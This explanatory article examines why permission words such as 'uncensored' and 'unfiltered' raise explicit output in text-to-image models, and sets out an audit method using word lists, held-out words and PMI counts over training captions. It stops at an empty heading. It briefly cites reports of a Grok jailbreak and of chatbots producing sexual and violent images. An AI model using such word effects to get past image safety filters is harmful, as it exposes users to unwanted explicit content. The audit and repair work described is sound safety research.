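# Why words like "uncensored" steer image models toward explicit pictures, and how to measure and remove the link

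## What permission words are and how an image model reads them

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Most words in a prompt name something a picture can show, such as an object, a colour, a place or a style, but "uncensored" means only that nobody has cut or covered anything. It doesn't specify what there was to cut. The model still turns the word into numbers, as it does with any other word, and those numbers can move the picture toward nudity or bloodshed even when the rest of the prompt mentions neither.

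A permission word signals that limits are absent or have been lifted, without naming what the picture shows. Examples include "uncensored", "unfiltered", "uncut" and "18+". The safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, has "uncensored" on its list of concepts to block. Explicit images are those that show nudity, sex or graphic violence. An audit has to count the sexual and violent images separately, because a word may raise one count without changing the other.

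Most of these words have innocent everyday uses. Unfiltered cider is cloudy because the maker left the sediment in, an unfiltered photograph has had no colour effect applied, and an unfiltered opinion is blunt. An uncut diamond is rough, while an uncut film includes all its scenes. Raw footage hasn't been edited. Explicit instructions are clear, but explicit lyrics contain swearing or sexual content. "18+" may mark a website or the door of a bar. "Uncensored" probably has the fewest innocent uses, but it can describe wartime letters and press archives. The neighbouring noun nearly always determines the meaning, so a good deal depends on how well a model uses that noun to interpret the word.

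No published study seems to deal with permission words. The nearest observation concerns an ordinary noun, "sarong". *Fake it till you make it* (2022) used Stable Diffusion, without its safety filter, to make artificial copies of a hundred everyday photo categories, and reported some nudity in two of them. A few of the "sarong" pictures showed partial nudity, and the effect grew when the researchers added a dictionary definition that describes a skirt wrapped around the body. They suspected the word "body", but this was an impression from looking through the output, and the definition also added many other words. "Body" also differs from permission words in that it names a body. The second category was ski masks against certain backgrounds, for which the researchers named no word as the cause. In mid-2026 Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers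 find*, which relayed a BBC story, and Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* described ChatGPT and Grok producing sexual and violent pictures from prompts that never asked for them.

### From the prompt to the picture

An image model first splits a prompt, such as the harmless "a glass of unfiltered cider on a wooden table", into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of CLIP's list as 49,152 entries. Common words usually get one token each, but rarer strings are split, so "18+" may become several tokens.

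The tokens then go into the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into the numbers that guide the image generator. It outputs an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each token. CLIP's base text encoder has twelve layers and uses lists of 512 numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's list, but in CLIP that information comes only from earlier tokens. In "a glass of unfiltered cider", the embedding at "unfiltered" therefore reflects "a glass of" but not "cider". The information that "unfiltered" describes cider can only appear in the embedding at "cider" and in the embedding at the marker that closes the prompt, which draws on the whole prompt.

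Next, a network called the image generator produces the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion is based on, in which the generator works on a compressed version of the image. The generator starts from random noise, which is fixed by a number called the seed, and removes a little of the noise at each step. Early diffusion models needed from 25 to 1,000 steps. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) takes 20 by default, and a faster version takes four.

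At every step the generator looks up the text through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the half-finished picture, one for each small region. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, one of each per token, and $d$ is the length of each query and key list. The product $QK^{T}$ scores how well each region matches each token, and the softmax turns a region's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The region then receives a mix of the values in those proportions. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) contains maps of these weights for single words, including "bear" and "bird" in a picture of both. Because the weights are always positive, every token contributes something to every region, so a word like "unfiltered", which doesn't name an object, can still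 alter the haze in the glass or the look of the whole scene.

The last ingredient is guidance. During training the generator sometimes receives the caption and sometimes a blank, so a single network learns to predict the noise both with text and without it. When it makes a picture, the system computes both predictions at each step and combines them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give the rule as

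$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z,c)=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c)-w\,\epsilon(z)$$

where $z$ is the noisy picture, $c$ the text, $\epsilon$ the predicted noise and $w$ the strength of the guidance. The right-hand side equals $\epsilon(z,c)+w\,[\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z)]$, that is, the prediction with the text plus $w$ further helpings of whatever difference the text made.

The rule also shows what happens to a single word. Let $c'$ be the same prompt with one word added. Subtract the guided prediction for $c$ from the one for $c'$, and the blank terms cancel:

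$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z,c')-\tilde{\epsilon}(z,c)=(1+w)\,[\epsilon(z,c')-\epsilon(z,c)]$$

Guidance therefore multiplies the word's effect on that step by $1+w$. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, used a setting of 7.0 in all their experiments on the Stable Diffusion architecture. In that model, the setting is the whole factor $1+w$, so guidance multiplies the word's effect by seven. This equality holds only for a single step from the same noisy picture, because later steps start from two pictures that already differ.

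Ho and Salimans also describe guidance in terms of probability. In the ideal case, it weights each picture by the ratio of its frequency with the text to its frequency without it, raised to the power $w$. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1 in 100 pictures made with no text would be explicit, and 4 in 100 made with a certain prompt. The ratio for explicit pictures is 4, and for the rest slightly under 1. With $w=1$ the explicit share rises from 4 to about 15 per cent, and with $w=2$ to about 41 per cent. Real generators do not follow the ideal exactly, as Ho and Salimans point out, but the arithmetic shows how a modest association in the training data could become a large one in the output. Stronger guidance also makes the pictures less varied, according to the standard account, which *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) repeats.

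### How a word without visual content gets a visual embedding

CLIP learned its embeddings through contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the web and trained two networks on them side by side, one for images and one for text. Both networks end in the same space, so a caption and a photograph become lists of equal length that one can compare directly. The measure is cosine similarity,

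$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, 32,768 in CLIP's case, and compares every image with every caption. Of the $N\times N$ combinations only $N$ are real. For image $i$, with embedding $u_i$ and true caption $v_i$, the loss is

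$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(u_i,v_k)/\tau)}$$

*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula under its usual name, InfoNCE. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption out of all the captions in the batch, and the loss shrinks as that probability nears one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect that probability. CLIP started $\tau$ at 0.07 and adjusted it during training. CLIP also computes the same loss from each caption to all the images in the batch, and averages the two losses.

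A batch of three shows the working. The similarities below are invented, and come from some early point in training.

| | "unfiltered cider in a glass" | "uncut diamond on velvet" | "uncensored photo set" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of cider | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Photo of a diamond | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| An explicit photo | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

With $\tau=0.07$, the model gives the cider photo's own caption a probability of 0.85, for a loss of 0.16. The diamond's caption gets 0.97, for a loss of 0.03. The explicit photo's caption gets only 0.58, and its loss of 0.55 is the largest of the three. This training step therefore adjusts the last row most, raising the 0.20 and lowering the 0.10 and 0.15 beside it.

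To raise the 0.20, training has to change how the text encoder represents "uncensored photo set". "Photo" and "set" accompany pictures of every kind, so over millions of batches the updates to their representations point in different directions and largely cancel. If "uncensored" mostly accompanies explicit images, its updates point in similar directions and add up. Its embedding ends up near those images even though the word describes nothing in them. The loss can't prevent this because it scores whole captions against whole images, so it doesn't train the encoder to distinguish a word that names something visible from a word that often appears alongside it. Radford and colleagues chose this objective because a model that had to predict a caption's exact words learned much more slowly.

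The push also depends on the other images in the batch. When they show unrelated things such as cider and diamonds, "uncensored" is an excellent clue to which image belongs to the caption. The word would not help if all the images were explicit and had similar captions, and the push would fade. Large mixed batches from the open web are much closer to the first case.

For "unfiltered", the same process gives a blend of cider, coffee, candid portraits and whatever else appeared with the word, each weighted by how often it appeared. Radford and colleagues gathered their image-text pairs by searching for about 500,000 terms, including every word that occurs at least a hundred times in the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. "Uncensored" is very likely common enough to have been one of those terms. We can't work out from the formula what its pictures showed, because that depends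 on how people used the word in web captions.

### Three kinds of text encoder

The account so far applies to text encoders trained on images and captions together. According to Wang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 both took their text embeddings from CLIP, an encoder of this kind. CLIP handles language fairly poorly. Wang and colleagues trained 27 image models with 12 text encoders, keeping the rest of the training recipe the same. The model using CLIP scored 0.622 for following prompts, against 0.741 for one using T5, a language model from Google. On prompts with negation, the scores were 0.480 and 0.599. This may matter for permission words, because several of them, such as "uncensored", are negations formed with a prefix. But results on sentences with "not" or "without" don't necessarily carry over to prefixes.

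The second design, T5, is an encoder trained only on text. Google's Imagen introduced it to large-scale image generation. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) kept T5 frozen, meaning its weights did not change while the generator trained. They found that enlarging the encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the generator did. Because T5 has never processed an image, its embeddings share no space with image embeddings, and a cosine similarity between "uncensored" and a photograph would be meaningless. A link to explicit images would have to form in two stages. T5 would place the word near others that appear near it in writing, and the generator, which trains on captioned pictures, would learn what to draw from that embedding. Some systems use both kinds of encoder, and *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit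 Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) groups FLUX, SD3 and SDXL together as "CLIP/T5-based."

Many systems of 2025 and 2026 use a large language model instead. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder called Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images. The system wraps the user's prompt in a fixed instruction to describe colour, quantity, shape, texture and so on, then passes the numbers from the encoder's last layer to the generator. Its successor uses Qwen3-VL (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). FLUX.2 (Black Forest Labs, 2025) uses a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters that also handles both text and images. Lens uses GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open language model, and takes numbers from four of its layers. GPT-OSS works with text only, so the third design also divides into encoders that have learned from pictures and encoders that have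 not.

Older encoders still do better in some setups. *i1* (2026) found that encoders from the T5Gemma family beat two small Qwen3-VL models, even after the researchers added Qwen-Image's fixed instruction. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) replaced a T5-type encoder with Qwen3-VL-8B and saw gains only when the text entered the generator in the same sequence as the image. With ordinary cross-attention, the newer encoder scored 65.52 on GenEval, a test of prompt-following, slightly below the older encoder's 67.30.

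A language model was trained on far more text about cider and diamonds than CLIP was, so it should be better at telling the senses of "unfiltered" apart. But in most of these models, as in CLIP, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the embedding of "unfiltered" can't reflect a noun that follows it. The chat format also adds tokens that can carry the word's meaning. Qwen-Image's encoder puts several fixed tokens after the user's text, and the generator receives their embeddings along with the rest. These tokens contain no words from the prompt, but because they come last they can absorb its meaning, and *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* treats them as places where that happens. A permission word's influence may therefore extend well beyond its own position.

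Developers usually freeze the encoder while they train the generator. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) points out that an encoder's weaknesses persist through training and into use, and an unwanted association could persist in the same way. The encoder might even be the main source of the link between "uncensored" and explicit pictures in some recent systems. Microsoft trained the generator in Lens on 800 million images, after filtering out explicit ones, with captions averaging 109 words and written by another model, GPT-4.1. These replaced alt-text, the text a web page attaches to an image. Captions that describe what is visible would seldom include "uncensored", so the generator's response to the word would depend largely on how the encoder, GPT-OSS, represents it.

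Language models also rewrite prompts before the encoder receives them. The Lens team call this standard practice in modern systems, and by default they use GPT-5.5 to expand a short request into a detailed one. In *Qwen-Image-PE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a rewriter of this kind and compared it with those made for HunyuanImage-2.1, ERNIE-Image and FLUX 3 Image Klein. Their larger version raised Qwen-Image-2.1's overall score on a general benchmark from 54.36 to 62.17 without changing the generator.

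A rewriter might turn "unfiltered cider" into a cloudy amber drink with sediment at the bottom of the glass, which removes both the word and its ambiguity. Given "uncensored", it might drop the word or add explicit details the user never wrote. If it adds them, the encoder and the generator would be following a plain description, and the association would lie in the language model that rewrote the prompt. An auditor can't tell where the association lies from the user's prompt and the finished picture alone, so they also need the rewritten prompt.

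## Possible explanations and the word list that separates them

If adding "uncensored" to a prompt makes explicit pictures more likely, there are at least five possible causes, and they need different fixes. New captions would help if the cause were the training data, but not if it were a chat system treating the word as an instruction. An auditor can separate most of the explanations by choosing test words well, because the explanations imply different effects for other words.

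### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is co-occurrence, meaning that the word often appeared in the captions of explicit training images and training moved its embedding toward them. The best evidence that captions have this kind of effect concerns gender. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to label the people in a collection of about 400 million web images as men or women. For each of some 2,600 words, mostly occupations and social roles, it calculated what share of the pictures with that word in their captions showed women. A linear fit on those shares predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in CLIP and in two versions of Stable Diffusion. The fit was weaker for a set of words that included more adjectives, and most permission words are adjectives. The study did not cover explicit images.

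Other words that don't mention nudity have led image models to produce more of it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) put the names of 50 countries or their peoples in front of "body" and found that "Japanese" gave significantly more nudity in Stable Diffusion than almost any other term. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) reported a stark difference between two prompts that differed only by the word "transgender". These words describe people, so they only partly indicate how a word like "uncut" would affect the images.

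The model may instead have correctly learned what "uncensored" means. Most of what people censor is sex and violence, so calling a picture uncensored implies that it contains something a censor would have removed. A human illustrator might draw the same conclusion. On this view, the association is part of knowing English, not a fault in training. If so, the model should also produce an ordinary timetable when prompted for an "uncensored railway timetable", and it should avoid explicit pictures when the prompt says "safe for work".

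"Uncensored" may also be too vague. It gives the generator nothing to draw, so the generator may fall back on whatever was common in its training pictures. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of fallback in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Unrelated prompts with unfamiliar words gave nearly identical pictures. For example, "pagpag", the Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, could produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

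Defaults also appear when a prompt is clear but leaves a detail open. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains prompts for 1,831 scenes that leave out details such as a person's gender or race. Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52 per cent of pictures and its opposite in 5 per cent. The researchers chose scenes where the model already leaned toward the stereotype, so the figures show how strong a default can be but are little evidence of how common defaults are. Defaults can explain explicit pictures only if the training data contained many of them. This explanation also implies that any equally uninformative adjective should produce explicit pictures as often as "uncensored" does.

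The link might also lie in the generator. The encoder would then only have to give "uncensored" a distinct embedding, and the generator would have learned what to draw for it from its own captioned pictures. Encoders such as T5 have never processed an image, so for them this must be at least part of the explanation. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its usual text encoder and with one that other researchers had trained to handle negation. Accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 per cent, although the two runs also used different guidance settings. One possible reason for the small gain is that the generator can't act on a better embedding of a phrase like "not red".

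Some evidence also points to the text encoder. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) replaced only the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the probability of inappropriate pictures fell by 13.5 points on one set of prompts and 22.6 on another. An encoder can therefore block such content, but the link may have started elsewhere. The co-occurrence and generator explanations can both be true, because the first concerns how the link arose and the second concerns where it lies. Locating the link requires swapping encoders, because test words alone can't show where it is.

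Finally, the language model that rewrites prompts in many chat systems may treat the word as an instruction about its own policy, since people also describe chatbots as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". It might then add explicit details or refuse the request. Either effect should disappear when the same generator receives the user's words directly. Auditors need to count refusals separately, because they could miss a word that triggers refusals if they look only at finished pictures. Refusals can be frequent even for ordinary requests. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image 21.2 per cent of the time, mostly for prompts about race, religion and professions.

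### Opposite words and the trouble with negation

Words that mean the opposite of "uncensored" give the sharpest test between meaning and co-occurrence. If "uncensored" works through its meaning, "safe for work" should lower the number of explicit pictures, but if it works through co-occurrence, "safe for work" could raise it. People seldom label a holiday photo safe for work, so the phrase may appear mostly where there is some doubt, and it is also part of "not safe for work". The auditor has to check this guess about captions by counting how often the phrase accompanies harmless pictures. If it mostly does, both explanations imply fewer explicit pictures, and the test can't distinguish them.

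"Censored" is a less clean test, because a censored photo also contained something that was then covered. A model that follows the word's meaning might well draw a body with a black bar across it. The auditor should record covered and visible nudity separately, because only visible nudity would count against the meaning explanation.

The test also depends on whether the model can tell a word from its negation, and models that combine images and text are bad at this. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples drawn from photographs, videos and medical scans. In one task the model must choose the right caption for a picture from four. The wrong captions include something absent from the picture or negate something present in it. On one photo collection, CLIP chose correctly 82 per cent of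 the time when the right caption described what the picture contained, but only 3 per cent when it described what the picture lacked.

Guessing would give 25 per cent, so CLIP must have been biased towards the wrong answers. Given a picture of a dog, it tends to pick "this image does not include a dog" because the caption mentions a dog. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias. Enlarging the model from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not help. Fine-tuning on tens of millions of synthetic captions with negation raised CLIP's overall accuracy on a second photo collection from 39.2 to 54.4 per cent. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the original CLIP's accuracy on that collection was 69.1 per cent for positive captions, 39.3 per cent for captions that mix positive and negative statements, and 6.8 per cent for purely negative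 ones.

The likely cause is that web captions rarely state what a picture lacks. A training batch almost never contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so a model can do well by treating a caption as an unordered bag of words. CLIP's text encoder does register negation, but CLIP makes little use of it when it compares text with images. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) used a language model to negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions using the numbers inside the encoder. At the fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99 per cent of the time.

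Sammani and colleagues also criticise NegBench's scoring of image searches, which accepts only one picture per query as correct even when several others fit. When they used a separate model to judge each result, CLIP's top picture matched the scene in 47 per cent of searches, and in 40 per cent it also left out the unwanted object. So most of the failures came from finding the wrong scene. The criticism doesn't apply to the multiple-choice results.

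Models built on large language models also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that performance dropped substantially when the questions contained negation. As models got larger, performance first worsened and then improved.

Image generators have the same weakness. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested three open generators on about 152,000 pairs of prompts, one positive and one negated, with the same seed for both. The score is how much the negation lowers an automatic rating of how clearly the negated concept appears, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no change. The best open model, FLUX.2, scored 0.038. On a smaller shared set of prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while the open models averaged 0.027.

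FLUX.2's score varied with the form of the negation. It was 0.058 when the prompt used an opposite word, such as "dirty" for "clean", 0.029 when it used a prefix or suffix, as in "unlit", and 0.027 when it used "no" or "not". The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the researchers set their thresholds by hand and the automatic labels agreed poorly with human ones. But human raters saw the unwanted thing in 87 per cent of the pictures they checked from negated prompts. Outright reversal, where the thing appears only when the prompt excludes it, occurred in 0.5 per cent of pairs.

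Elfatairy and colleagues found a similar pattern with 4,800 prompts and eleven model set-ups. Averaged over the models, requests like "a red cup" succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time and requests like "a non-red cup" 31.3 per cent. In 41.5 per cent of the unmet requirements, the picture showed exactly what the prompt ruled out.

For permission words, this means that a rise in the explicit count from both "censored" and "uncensored" has two possible explanations. Co-occurrence could cause it, but so could a model that represents the concept of censorship fairly well and fails to distinguish the two forms. Adding opposites that share no stem with a permission word, such as "family-friendly", helps separate these explanations. If "family-friendly" lowers the explicit count while "censored" raises it, poor handling of negation is the better explanation.

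None of these studies tested permission words, so their results may not fully apply here. "Uncensored" is a common word, so a model could have learned it whole, without working it out from "un-" and "censored". The negation results weaken the idea that a model assembles the meaning from parts, but they have much less bearing on whether it learned the meaning from use.

A model's strong defaults can also make results misleading. In the scenes where Qwen-Image leaned most heavily toward a stereotype, Dai and colleagues found that it followed 97 per cent of requests for the stereotype and 54 per cent of requests for the opposite. When asked for the opposite, it still drew the stereotype in 31 per cent of pictures. "Safe for work" might likewise fail to lower the explicit count because the default is too strong. An increase over the same prompt with no test word is therefore much stronger evidence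 than the absence of a decrease.

### Building the list

The list below is a starting point. Each entry except the harmless phrases goes into the same set of ordinary prompts, and each prompt also runs once without a test word.

| Group | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Permission words | uncensored, unfiltered, uncut, 18+ | The words under test |
| Opposites with the same stem | censored, filtered | Show whether the prefix makes a difference |
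| Other opposites | safe for work, family-friendly, all ages | Separate meaning from co-occurrence |
| Positive controls | nude, bloody | Show that the test can detect explicit pictures |
| Neutral adjectives | unpainted, unframed, brash | Show what any added adjective does |
| Invented adjectives | morvish | Show what a word without meaning does |
| Harmless phrases | unfiltered cider, uncensored railway timetable | Show whether the noun settles the sense |

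In practice, the positive controls come first. If "nude" doesn't raise the count of sexual images, either the generator can't produce them or the classifier misses them, so a flat result for "uncensored" wouldn't show that the word has no effect. Violence needs its own control because a system may block nudity but still produce violent images.

The neutral adjectives should be about as frequent as the permission words, since a model has had less chance to learn a rare word. Girrbach and colleagues dropped every word that appeared fewer than 100 times in the captions because they couldn't estimate its bias reliably. An auditor could use the same minimum. Some of the adjectives should begin with "un-", in case the prefix has an effect.

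A word's tone may also affect how sexualised a picture looks. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues generated pictures of people from flattering, unflattering and neutral descriptions and asked social media users to rate 1,200 of them. Unflattering traits such as "a wide nose" led to higher ratings for sexualised content, whatever the person's gender, although a wide nose is not sexual. Permission words often sound provocative, so comparing them only with bland words like "unpainted" could make an effect of their tone look like an effect of their meaning. The list includes "brash" to help tell the two apart.

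Among the harmless phrases, the unusual ones are more informative. A model may have seen "unfiltered cider" often enough to learn it as a unit, so its pictures for that phrase are weak evidence of how it interprets "unfiltered". It has probably never seen the phrase "uncensored railway timetable", so it has to combine the meanings of the separate words.

Each language needs its own word list and its own counts, rather than a translated list. Languages form negation in different ways, and *Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models* introduced a benchmark in seven languages, including Arabic, Mandarin and Tagalog, to test whether fixes developed for English work in other languages. Captions in each language also use permission words differently.

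With the list in place, the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | "Safe for work" raises the explicit count and often accompanies explicit images in captions | Words that accompany explicit images equally often have opposite effects, according to their meaning |
| Meaning | Permission words raise the count, "family-friendly" lowers it and the timetable stays a timetable | "Family-friendly" raises the count, or the timetable prompt produces nudity |
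| Vagueness | Neutral and invented adjectives raise the count as much as "uncensored" | Only permission words raise it |
| Generator | Two generators with the same encoder respond differently to the word | The effect follows the encoder from one generator to another |
| Policy | The effect disappears when the generator receives the user's own words | The effect is just as large without the language model |

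The explanation may differ from word to word. The effect of "18+" could come from captions on adult websites, while "unfiltered" might have an effect only in chat systems. An average over all permission words would hide the difference.

### Why some words must stay out of the repair

Removing the link requires example words, and the removal may work only on those words, so a good result on them is little evidence about others. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) erased one keyword at a time and then tested prompts about related ones. Erasing "weapons" scored 100 per cent on prompts about weapons but 17 per cent on prompts about blood. Results could also depend on which of two related words was erased. Erasing "nudity" scored 100 per cent on prompts about "seductive", but erasing "seductive" scored only 20 per cent on prompts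 about nudity.

Attempts to fix negation have run into a similar problem. ConCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on negated captions that all followed a single template. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gives nearly the same embedding to every negated caption, whichever object is negated. It had learned to recognise the template but no longer captured the content.

As a safeguard, the auditor should randomly hold out some words, perhaps a third of each group, before measuring anything. An auditor who chooses them after seeing the results could pick the easy ones, even unintentionally. Words with the same stem should stay together, since using "censored" in the repair also helps with "uncensored". The held-out set should include at least one permission word that isn't a negation, such as "18+", and some harmless phrases, such as "unfiltered cider", to check that the repair doesn't ruin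 the pictures they produce. The auditor measures the held-out words before and after the repair, but the people who carry it out should not see them. Because there are few permission words, the held-out set will be small, and one or two words that resist the repair can change the overall result.

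## Counting the words in training captions

If "uncensored" leads to explicit pictures because of the images it accompanied in training, many of the captions containing it should belong to explicit images. An auditor with the training data can check by counting how often each word on the list accompanies an explicit image. The counts also test guesses about the other words, for example that "safe for work" mostly appears with harmless pictures.

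### How alt-text is written and collected

Most captions in large web collections are alt-text, a line of text that a web page can attach to an image. Browsers display it if the image doesn't load, and screen readers read it aloud to blind visitors. Many site owners leave it out or write it carelessly. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1 per cent of home-page images had no alt-text and 10.9 per cent of the rest had something uninformative, such as "blank". *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) describes captions that omit important information, misdescribe the picture or contain file names and stray characters. Search engines also use alt-text to identify images, so many owners write it to attract searches, using the words that customers type whether or not the picture shows what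 those words mean.

The best-documented collections come from LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes links to images together with their alt-text. For its largest collection, LAION-5B, it searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) describes how LAION then dropped captions of fewer than five characters, used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and removed English pairs that scored below 0.28. This cut more than 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion pairs, 2.3 billion of them with English captions. Those captions average 67 characters, or about a dozen words, so one word can make up a good part of what a model learns from a caption.

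### "Uncensored" as a product label

Japanese law helps explain how "uncensored" became a selling point. Article 175 of the criminal code, which dates from 1907, bans the sale of obscene material and allows prison sentences of up to two years. The code doesn't define obscenity, so courts have had to define it. Most producers of pornography protect themselves by covering the genitals with a pixelated mosaic or a black bar, and an industry body reviews videos and games to make sure they comply. Distributors have sometimes removed the covering for release abroad, so the same work can exist in two versions, with "uncensored" as the label for the one without the covering.

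In this use, the word makes sense only for a work that had something to cover, so a shop has no reason to put it on a picture of a mountain. We would therefore expect a large share of the captions containing it to belong to explicit images, even if there are few such captions. This is only an expectation, because nobody seems to have published a count of "uncensored" in training captions.

Fans on image boards label pictures with tags, and they treat censorship as something visible in the picture. *Danbooru2021*, a dataset built from uploads to the best-known anime board between May 2005 and the end of 2021, recommends such boards because their users provide detailed annotations. Danbooru lists its censorship tags under image composition, beside those for backgrounds and colours. A model trained on such tags would learn about censorship more directly than one trained on alt-text.

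Boards also rate how explicit a picture is, but these ratings don't always separate sex from violence. On a small board for fans of a fantasy serial, the "explicit" rating includes gore as well as nudity, according to The Wandering Inn Wiki's *Booru:Tagging Guideline*.

Less is known about violent images. People may well use "uncensored", "uncut" and "raw" for footage of wars and accidents that a broadcaster would blur or shorten, but no published figures seem to show how often. The auditor should count violent images anyway.

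### The counting procedure

The auditor first has to find every caption that contains the word, using a search that matches only whole words. Otherwise, a search for "censored" also finds "uncensored", and one for "filtered" finds "unfiltered", which inflates the counts for these opposites on the word list. "18+" needs extra care because many search tools treat a plus sign as "one or more of the previous character", so the pattern matches part of "2018". Even a correct search for "18+" will find captions about toys for children of "18+ months".

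Next, the auditor runs two classifiers on the images paired with those captions, one for sexual content and one for violence. The classifiers should use only the image, because if they also used the caption, they might label a picture explicit because its caption contains "uncensored", and the count would be circular. The auditor then runs the same classifiers on a random sample of the whole collection to estimate the base rate, which is the share of all images that are explicit, regardless of caption.

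Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the two shares. For a word $w$ and explicit images $e$,

$$\text{PMI}(w,e)=\log_2\frac{P(w,e)}{P(w)\,P(e)}=\log_2\frac{P(e\mid w)}{P(e)}$$

$P(w,e)$ is the share of all pairs that have both the word and an explicit image, and $P(w)\,P(e)$ is what that share would be if the two were unrelated. The second form is easier to use because it is just the explicit share of the word's own images divided by the base rate. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. A PMI of zero means the word's images are explicit as often as any others, and a negative PMI means they are explicit less often.

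Suppose a collection has 100 million pairs and 3 per cent of its images are explicit. These numbers and those in the table are invented, but the 3 per cent is realistic. According to Beaumont, LAION's classifier flagged 2.9 per cent of the English pairs in LAION-5B as unsafe.

| Word | Captions | With explicit images | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncensored | 20,000 | 12,000 | 600 | 20 | 4.3 bits |
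| unfiltered | 50,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1.7 | 0.7 bits |

In this example 95 per cent of the images captioned "unfiltered" are harmless, so a model's training examples for the word would mostly be cider and portraits, with a slight excess of explicit pictures. "Uncensored" is a strong clue that an image is explicit, even though it appears in the captions of only 12,000 of the collection's 3 million explicit images, or 0.4 per cent. An auditor who looked for the most common caption words among explicit images could miss it.

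PMI values for sexual and violent images are hard to compare, because the highest possible value depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 3 per cent, a word that appeared only with explicit images would score 5.1 bits. If 0.1 per cent of images were violent, the maximum would be 10 bits, and a word would score 4.3 bits if only 2 per cent of its images were violent. In the table, "uncensored" has the same score, but 60 per cent of its images are explicit. The auditor should therefore report these percentages along with the PMI.

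Scores for rare words are less reliable. A word with five captions, three of them for explicit images, also scores 4.3 bits, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its explicit share runs from 23 to 88 per cent. For a word with 20,000 captions, 12,000 of them for explicit images, the interval runs from 59 to 61 per cent. Both intervals assume that the captions are independent, but many are copies. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, cite an estimate that nearly 30 per cent of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, consists of duplicates. A single product photo on many shopping sites could account for hundreds of captions. It makes sense to count both with and without the copies, because the model trained on them but they are weak evidence of how widely people use the word.

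### Published counts of other words

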